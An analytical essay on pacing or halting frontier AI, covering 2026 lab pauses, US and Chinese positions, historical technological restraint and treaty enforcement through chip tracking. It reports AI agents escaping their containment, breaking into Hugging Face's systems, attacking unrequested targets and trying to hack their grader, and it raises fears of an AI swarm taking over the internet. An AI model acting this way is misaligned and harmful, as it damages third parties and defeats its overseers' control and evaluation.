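Grace also questioned who "we" are when people say that if we slow down, China will win. She pointed out that if China is the only reason the United States won't slow down, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both do so. Countries have also converged on caution without any treaty. Her examples are human cloning and the genetic editing of babies, which could make a country more competitive but which hardly any country pursues.

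### What the companies did in 2026

The strict form of the race argument, that no company can risk slowing down alone, failed several times in 2026. In August OpenAI's AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its frontier development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). According to The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?*, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on its "latest models intended for deployment" for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned run of that kind. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI reported in *Managing Frontier AI Risk* (2026).

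Anthropic followed with a longer delay of at least six weeks, moving the first stage of training for its next leading model from November 2026 to January 2027, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). The company wanted time to protect its models from theft, clean up its training data and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues. Sam Altman wrote on the same day that OpenAI had slowed its own work "at a real competitive cost".

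These delays are evidence that a company can slow down somewhat despite competition. The two-player example doesn't show this because it offers only two choices, whereas a real company can slow down by a week or a year. Grace suspected that people who worry about AI tend to treat any nonzero force as unlimited, and so assume that nobody can resist commercial pressure to build something.

But the delays lasted only weeks, and OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, between its two pauses. The problems could also have hurt each company directly, and a company whose agents break into other firms' computers has good commercial reasons to fix them. The pauses therefore show that a laboratory will accept a short delay for its own security, but they are much weaker evidence that it would accept a year's delay to reduce a risk that mostly falls on other people.

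Some AI company leaders now describe the danger as large enough to change the game. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes (quoted in Willison 2026). He thought that no laboratory could align and monitor AI well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Altman had already told reporters in July that pacing was "in everyone's interest" and that OpenAI had helped word the employees' letter, Axios reported. If the heads of the leading companies mean this, they believe that L is greater than 1 and want assurance about what the others will do.

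### What changed in Amodei's view

Dario Amodei, who gave one of the clearest statements of the inevitability argument, later changed his mind. In a January 2026 essay, he called stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi objected that Amodei was in effect affirming a commitment to racing. But Amodei also wrote in his January essay that there was a decent chance much stronger action would be justified one day, if people had stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

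By September Amodei believed he had such evidence. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. The agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

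He therefore proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

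Amodei still thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

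In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and a general pacing of the frontier. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor.

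In January he denied that anybody could slow AI substantially, but since September he has argued that companies and governments can and must slow it by a useful amount. He has therefore given up the claim that delay is impossible, which is the claim opponents of pacing most need.

He still opposes a halt or a general pause. In November he called "stopping or pausing AI development" both "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can, he believes, build it safely. Only the first reason comes from the race argument. He added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. That promise is hard to reconcile with the race argument, since Anthropic's rivals might continue. It suggests that he opposes a halt at least as much because he is confident in safety as because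 he fears losing the race.

His position on China has changed least. In September he wanted a slowdown that preserved the American lead, and he still supported a ban on selling advanced chips to China. In a paper on scenarios for 2028, Anthropic likewise argues that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, this policy widens the gap between the first and second teams so that the leader can use some of that lead to work on safety. It doesn't require China to slow down voluntarily, but it allows a slowdown only as long as the lead lasts.

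Amodei also disputes that competition always rewards haste. He calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in adopting the practice. In the two-player example, this would raise the payoff for pacing. But he concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

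### What Washington and Beijing say

American officials have mostly used competition with China as an argument against stopping. In September 2026 the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the United States would lose its advantage over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted laboratories to be accountable for what they create but also thought it important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reports both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, and cites Chinese experts who think that Amodei and his American opponents both want to contain China.

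People in China make the race argument too. In *Why AI race with US is a ‘knockout game’*, Zhou (2026) reports an academic's warning that China must overhaul its innovation system or risk a loss of power that could even affect its position towards Taiwan. Each country can point to the other as the reason it can't slow down, as the two-player example would predict.

The Chinese government rejected Amodei's September proposal within two days. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry called his warning fearmongering. Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was "pursuing technological hegemony in AI". In the same report, the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang identified a real tension in the plan.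 Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's cooperation, but he also wants to deny China chips and widen the American lead. A rival can see an offer to slow down as another way of racing when it comes with an attempt to slow the rival down more.

The next day the foreign ministry gave a more constructive answer. It said that no country or company could produce effective solutions alone and that AI governance needed genuine multilateralism, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义* (2026). Premier Li Qiang has also acknowledged the danger, warning that the world risks "losing control" of technologies such as AI if governments regulate them too slowly, as The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid losing control* reports.

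Others in China doubt that the danger has reached them yet. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, said in September that Chinese laboratories could not yet perceive the risks that American ones were reporting, and should build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). In the two-player example, Xu is a player who puts L below 1. No promise of American restraint would persuade such a player to pace, but evidence of the risks might, particularly if Chinese laboratories had an accident of their own.

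On 2 December several senior Chinese specialists responded to Amodei and Altman at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI. He did not want regulators to hold back progress over any single worry. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, thought evidence and market forces should set the pace, and compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules coexist with innovation. The speakers are influential advisers, but their remarks are not government decisions. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises the *South China Morning Post*'s report on the forum.

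Gao would still restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to Amodei's concern about AI that builds its successors, so a rule on self-improving systems might have a better chance in both countries than a general slowdown, even though their officials disagree about terminology. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it.

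After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, their governments also announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents. In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown. Four days later, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". The Chinese record of their meeting gives little more detail. Kanchwala notes that the status of the dialogue and the notification system is unclear.

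It is still unclear whether China would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally, because nobody has publicly offered it one. The proposal Beijing rejected came with chip controls and would have preserved an American lead. Those terms were not the only reason for the refusal, since Gao and Xu objected to slowing down as such. An offer on equal terms would also need a way to check that each side kept to it.

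### Whether pacing serves the leading companies

Critics in China and the United States suspect that the companies calling for a slowdown want to protect themselves from competition. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributes the call to a wish to keep their market dominance. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within hours of Amodei's September essay, and Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps. The newspaper's reporters found this agreement among rivals suspicious because the same companies were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares to the public. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who give their models away. In the United States, Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan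 "regulatory capture", which is the use of public rules to serve the industry or companies they are supposed to restrain.

It is reasonable to suspect that leading AI companies support coordinated slowdowns and chip controls partly out of commercial interest. A rule that slowed every developer equally would tend to keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei himself says that one advantage of coordinated pacing is that developers would not have to sacrifice their commercial position. Competitors who agree to limit how fast they improve their products may also be forming a cartel, which is one reason he thinks some kinds of coordination would need government support. Chip controls directly benefit American laboratories, whether or not they improve safety.

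Even so, a company can gain from a rule that the public also needs. In the two-player example, both developers prefer pacing together to racing each other, and an agreement that left them worse off would not last. The charge also doesn't fit some of the facts well. Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their own work before any law required it, which gave competitors time to catch up. Many of the people who asked for pacing in July were employees with no part in setting their companies' strategy, although some presumably own shares.

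Whether a rule amounts to regulatory capture depends mostly on who has to obey it and who writes it. A licence that every developer must buy would burden newcomers most. A limit on only the most capable models would first restrict Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while smaller companies could keep catching up until their models reached the same level. Amodei's proposal to wait before using a much stronger model to help build its successor is closer to such a limit. It would still favour the leading companies if they had a large say in defining "much stronger", or if the wait began only after they had pulled far ahead.

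## Past technologies that were delayed, limited or abandoned

People have many times chosen not to develop or use a valuable technology when they could have, and this history of technological restraint weakens the argument that AI development is inevitable. It is harder to find a case in which people held back a technology they wanted as much as companies and governments now want frontier AI.

### How researchers collected the cases

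In *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay on the legal website Verfassungsblog, the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas argued that technological restraint is more common than most people think. He listed about 160 candidate cases, though he wrote that many needed much more investigation. Some were unintended delays. For example, English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Others were deliberate. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, was never built, and states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. AI is also on the list, because in the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think".

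Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect, but better than one would expect if states and companies had simply followed their interests. Some of his explanations are disputable. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the batteries of the time were also poor. And an accidental delay is not evidence that a government could stop AI on purpose.

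AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks more narrowly for cases in which somebody could have gained a lot from a technology but gave it up out of concern about harm to others. Its researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature. One of them, Jeffrey Heninger, has studied three cases closely: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet), and challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, and estimates that the reluctance to run challenge trials led to between 100,000 and a million additional deaths during the Covid-19 pandemic.

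AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* mainly concludes from these cases that social norms can hold back even very valuable technologies, especially when enforceable rules support those norms. Scientists have the most influence early on. Climate researchers long treated geoengineering as taboo, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Papers on the subject then increased more than twentyfold in two years. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people blame them for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something good.

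According to the same analysis, the biggest reason for doubt is that nobody knows how tempted any particular actor was. For example, society would have gained enormously from earlier Covid vaccines, but it isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned more by selling them two months sooner.

### Biologists stop their own experiments

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to work with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues warned him that the genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and he put the work aside. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two types of experiment. One gave bacteria antibiotic resistance that their species did not already have. The other linked genes from animal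 viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move between bacteria.

Many scientists protested against the moratorium on recombinant DNA work, but all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Only four or five voted against the final statement, according to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, adopted the statement as interim rules. The full guidelines of 1976 required airlocks and protective clothing for the most dangerous work. For some experiments, scientists had to use bacteria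 so weakened that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Officials did not substantially relax the limits until the end of 1978.

The moratorium held partly because the NIH paid for most of this research and could withdraw its money. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) also credited the scientists doing the work, who had raised the alarm themselves and settled the issue before a lasting opposition formed. The moratorium seems to have delayed research only briefly. At an earlier meeting, in 1973, a Yale researcher had made a version of the benefits argument, saying that the lives saved by cancer research might justify even five or ten deaths. The feared hazards never appeared, and Berg counted hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years without a documented harm to public health.

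Commercial interest soon strained the rules. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the moratorium, on behalf of Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in 1976. The following year, researchers at his university cloned a rat insulin gene with a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, and kept working with the clones after discovering the breach. Genentech legally avoided the guidelines by building artificial genes, which the rules did not cover, and by September 1978 it had made human insulin in bacteria. Berg himself thought that a meeting like Asilomar would fail on questions where economic self-interest is strong, and it is plainly strong in frontier AI.

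### Gene-edited children

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that later generations inherit the change. CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA, made this a practical possibility after 2012. *Trust in Science* points out that scientists responded much as they had in the 1970s, with informal talks, a published call for a ban and then a conference. Many countries already had laws against the practice.

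In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His case shows that a norm without inspections can't stop a determined scientist. Still, his breach did not set off a race to edit embryos. Demand was weak, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. The restraint mainly disadvantages the few couples who can't do this.

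The restraint on editing human embryos is now under pressure. In June, the Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reported that researchers had used base editing, which often works better than earlier CRISPR methods and may make it possible to engineer embryos. In September, Stein's *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* (2026) described a start-up, Origin Genomics, that hopes to prove the benefits outweigh the risks. KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* notes that people whose own disease responds to gene editing can still pass the mutation to their children, so success in treating patients may also increase demand for embryo editing. If people oppose a technology mainly because it isn't safe yet, their opposition will weaken as it becomes safer. Supporters of a temporary pause on AI would welcome that result, but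 supporters of a permanent halt would need a different reason.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 188 member states. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that nobody has documented a biological attack by one state on another during the treaty's first 50 years.

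The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme ever known. It had tens of thousands of workers, many of them at Biopreparat, which was officially a civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992.

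The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system, partly because biological weapons programmes are hard to identify. A laboratory that makes vaccines needs much of the same equipment. Most states complied anyway because they gave up little. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the attacker's own troops. President Richard Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed, and the United States kept its nuclear weapons.

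Secret development might matter more for AI than for biological weapons. A country can build biological weapons and never use them, but if superintelligence can escape control, building it may itself be fatal. A treaty on AI would therefore need to catch the kind of cheating that the biological weapons treaty missed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies on the monitoring of chips, and argues that this is feasible because so few places can make advanced ones.

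### Chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would deplete the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray-can uses in 1978, and British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which every member of the United Nations has since joined. The protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs. Later amendments required a near-total phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

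A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could sell replacements to the same customers. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change. Treaty members also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-members, so a country could gain little by staying out. In the two-player game of pacing and racing, these measures lowered the payoff for racing alone.

Cheating was also easy to detect, because CFCs build up in the air, where any country can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions then fell. The main drawback was that many of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too.

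The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), is probably the best example of the whole world giving up a profitable product. But people could keep their refrigerators because other chemicals replaced CFCs. A ban on frontier AI would be comparable only if narrower tools could do most of what buyers want from general models.

### Nuclear power and the lives it could have saved

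Limiting a technology can also lead to deaths. Many countries have blocked or limited nuclear power, often after local protests grew into national movements. Developers cancelled a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in 1964. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and Germany decided to close its plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight made plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build.

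These limits also slowed improvements in nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost of building more by a roughly constant fraction. If that fraction were 20%, five doublings would cut the cost to about a third of its original level (0.8⁵ = 0.33), while stopping after two would leave it at 64%. With fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and the high cost then became another reason not to build them.

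When nuclear power was restricted, much of the electricity came from coal instead, which causes deadly air pollution. AI Impacts estimates that the restrictions have caused 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, along with $1 billion to $10 billion in costs. Any such estimate depends on how much coal power the missing reactors would have replaced.

The victims of coal smoke are much harder to identify than those of a reactor accident, so voters and regulators have little reason to count them. Someone who dies because AI research stopped before it found a cure would be just as hard to identify. This is a strong point in favour of the benefits argument, but it doesn't show how many people a halt would harm. Analysts could compare nuclear plants with coal plants because nuclear plants had been producing electricity for decades when Germany decided to close its own, but there is no such record for superintelligence.

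### The failure to prevent a nuclear arms race

Restraint failed with nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States, then the only country that had them, proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to destroy them first. The talks deadlocked, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949. Each country later built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

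*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons researchers have drawn from this period. Some emphasise that the great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race, which suggests that a new technology can briefly make ambitious plans possible. Another lesson is that rivals are unlikely to see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. Beijing made much the same complaint about Dario Amodei's proposal to slow AI down while preserving the American lead.

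The failure was only partial, since most countries that considered building the bomb ended up without one. Several had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, which reduced their need for their own weapons. The two main rivals had no such protection. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, draws on this difference in a reply to Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*. He supports agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals but would oppose NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons while Russia and China kept theirs.

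### Why nobody knows how often restraint works

Researchers can't calculate a success rate because nobody has a list of every serious attempt to restrain a valuable technology, including the failures. If all 160 of Maas's candidates were real successes, the rate would be 80% if people had made 200 attempts and 1% if they had made 16,000.

Some biases make restraint seem rarer than it is. The atomic bomb is far better known than the radiological weapons that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned. Maas adds that when a state gives up a technology, people later tend to assume it would never have worked. That is true in some cases, but he found that in a few others decision-makers seem to have cared about the risks, a treaty, their country's reputation or public pressure.

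Other biases make restraint seem more common. Both Maas and AI Impacts searched for technologies that people had held back, so they were more likely to find successes than failures. Some violations are also secret. The Soviet Union secretly violated the ban on biological weapons, so an observer in 1985 who believed its statements would have counted the ban as a success. And a technology that people have given up so far, such as embryo editing, may only be delayed.

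Sharpe cites past restraint to argue that inevitability is a choice and not a physical law. A single clear case disproves the claim that people never hold back valuable technologies, so even a biased list of cases can support that conclusion. But a biased list is a poor basis for estimating the chance that people could hold back AI.

### How far frontier AI resembles these cases

| Case | Demand | Substitutes | Who could build it | Result |
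|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific at first, then commercial | Safer experiments | Many laboratories, most with the same funder | Seven-month stop, then safety rules |
| Embryo editing | Weak | Embryo testing | Any skilled laboratory | A ban with a known breach |
| Biological weapons | Weak for most states | Other weapons | Many states | No documented attack by a state, but a huge secret programme |
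| CFCs | Strong | New chemicals | A few large companies | Near-total phase-out |
| Nuclear power | Strong | Coal and gas | A few companies, with a licence | Limits in some countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Very strong among rivals | An ally's protection, for some | A few states | An arms race, though most programmes ended |
| Frontier AI | Very strong | Narrower tools, in part | A few companies | Undecided |

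Restraint worked best where people wanted little from the technology or could get most of its benefits another way. Frontier AI doesn't fit this pattern well. Companies expect to keep much of the value their models create, whereas the gains from nuclear power or faster vaccine trials would have gone largely to the public. Maas noted in 2022 that people have found it easier to abandon technologies that took a long time to develop before they earned any money. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while developing the next.

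A more hopeful similarity is that only a few companies can train the most capable models. Visible harm helped the campaigns against CFCs and nuclear power, and AI has begun to cause it too, most clearly when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in August 2026. Maas also wrote that AI lacked public aversion, but by 2025 most Americans in one poll opposed building superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe. The short pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resembled the start of the recombinant DNA moratorium because the people doing the work called for caution, although no common rule bound their competitors.

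AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that make partial success less useful. AI Impacts points out that an inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. Limits on sales might slow AI less than they slowed reactors, because a company can use an unreleased model to help build the next one. A more serious problem, also raised by AI Impacts, is that restraint that worked as well as it did for nuclear power would not be enough if a single AI system could cause a global disaster. With nuclear power, a country that builds half as many plants roughly halves its risk.

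These cases therefore disprove the broad premise that nobody ever holds back a valuable technology, but not the narrower claim by Barnett and colleagues about technologies with overwhelming advantages and no substitute. Most of the cases don't test that claim, because the technology had a substitute or its advantage was small. Nuclear weapons come closest to testing it, and restraint failed between the two main rivals. But one case is too few to establish a general rule, especially since the rivals in 1946 were bargaining over a weapon that one of them already had and knew how to control. By contrast, nobody has superintelligence yet, and if the people who fear it are right, the country that builds it first might not be able to control it.

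## Whether a halt could be enforced and whether it could backfire

The inevitability argument depends on the claim that no halt could last. Even rival governments that wanted a halt would have to keep detecting violations early enough to respond. Some critics add that even an enforced pause could do harm.

### Why most proposals control chips

Developers make AI more capable with more compute, better algorithms and better data. People can copy algorithms and data and send them abroad in seconds, but compute requires physical chips, and very few companies can make the best ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the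 factory to the data centre, and governments could stop production as a last resort.

Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use a lot of electricity and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI had found the buildings for only 15% of the chips, but it was looking only for the largest sites and lacked a government's powers. It is more worrying that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

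Enforcing a halt would require watching more than the famous AI companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the leading developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest could in principle train models too.

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, whereas a few chips can run the finished model. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, bases much of his analysis of enforcement on this difference. (He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) Governments can concentrate on large facilities until someone trains a dangerous model, but after that they would have to worry about almost anybody with a copy and a few good chips.

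### What a treaty would have to check

MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed proposal in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its rules for training runs, chips and research closely resemble those in Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty. It would still let people use existing models. The United States and China would lead the coalition and start as the only members of its executive council. Each could independently check the other's compliance. Violators would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then stronger measures to disrupt their work. The conditions for lifting the restrictions would include years of success in solving alignment problems.

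MIRI's team estimates that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a halt by both countries without global enforcement might last a couple of years. The team believes the full agreement it proposes would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concedes that the political will doesn't exist.

Koopmanschap and Barten examined eight proposals of this kind and divided enforcement into three tasks. Inspectors must ensure that nobody misuses chips in monitored facilities, that new chips go only to such facilities, and that no large stock of existing chips remains hidden. The proposals offer the most for the first task, for which inspectors can use cameras, power measurements and checks built into the chips. If these don't give enough certainty, inspectors can have the facility switched off.

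The two researchers expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. As developers need less compute to build a dangerous model, inspectors must find smaller facilities, which look more like ordinary buildings. The other two tasks get more expensive but don't become impossible in the same way. If governments track every new chip, they need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins, so an early agreement would be easier to enforce than a late one. The study considers only technical feasibility and excludes consumer graphics chips. It also leaves out national sovereignty and commercial secrecy, which would probably lead governments to allow less inspection than the study finds feasible.

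Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that might help, including protection for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and auditors stationed inside AI companies. The auditors would resemble the full-time government inspectors that American nuclear plants have had since 1978. Scher, who also co-wrote MIRI's agreement, warns that some measures aren't ready and that others may prove undesirable. It helps that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But this helps less as AI systems take over the research, because software is much easier to copy and harder to find than a human expert.

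Even a modest slowdown needs some way to check compliance. In September 2026, five state lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California asked the leading laboratories to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify (Bores, Gounardes et al., *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). An agreement among a few American companies would be simpler to inspect than a treaty, but Barnett points out that governments need largely the same equipment and inspectors to slow AI with high confidence as to halt it.

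### How certain detection must be

Inspectors don't have to catch every violation to deter cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. In one example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that secretly continues gets 3.2 if the other doesn't find out in time. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. With these payoffs, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating worse on average than pausing.

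If *p* is the probability of timely detection, cheating has an expected payoff of 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). This equals the 2.5 from complying when *p* is about 32%, so a one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to make cheating worse than complying. But a country that cheated anyway would then succeed about 68% of the time. That may be tolerable if cheating brings only a temporary advantage, but not if one secret project could end in human extinction, so people who fear that outcome would need much better detection.

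Gan's main finding is that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. He assumes that the world's AI compute continues to double every six months during the pause, so a country that breaks the agreement later can advance faster. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch the halted leader. This falls to 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. With less time to react, the countries need more intensive monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than they gain from the agreement. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and is not worth making at all if it costs twice as much.

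These dates depend on invented payoffs and are not forecasts. The direction of the result is more believable than the numbers, and it suggests that a long pause would also have to limit chip production. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a five-year pause, far longer than could be sustained in Gan's example without cheaper monitoring or other safeguards.

### What better algorithms do to a fixed limit

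A limit on training compute weakens as researchers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* operations permits a model that would once have needed *C* × *g*ᵗ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ operations would after two years permit a model that once needed 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10²⁷.

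Barnett cites estimates of the rate that range from 3 to 60. The highest are disputed, because gains look larger when researchers measure them from a model whose developers used compute wastefully. The table shows how much the rate matters, including for the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's agreement.

| Efficiency gain per year | What a limit of 10²⁶ permits after two years | Time until a model that needs 10²⁶ today needs only 10²⁴ |
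|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 years |
| 60-fold | 3.6 × 10²⁹ | 1.1 years |

Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability almost eightfold each year.

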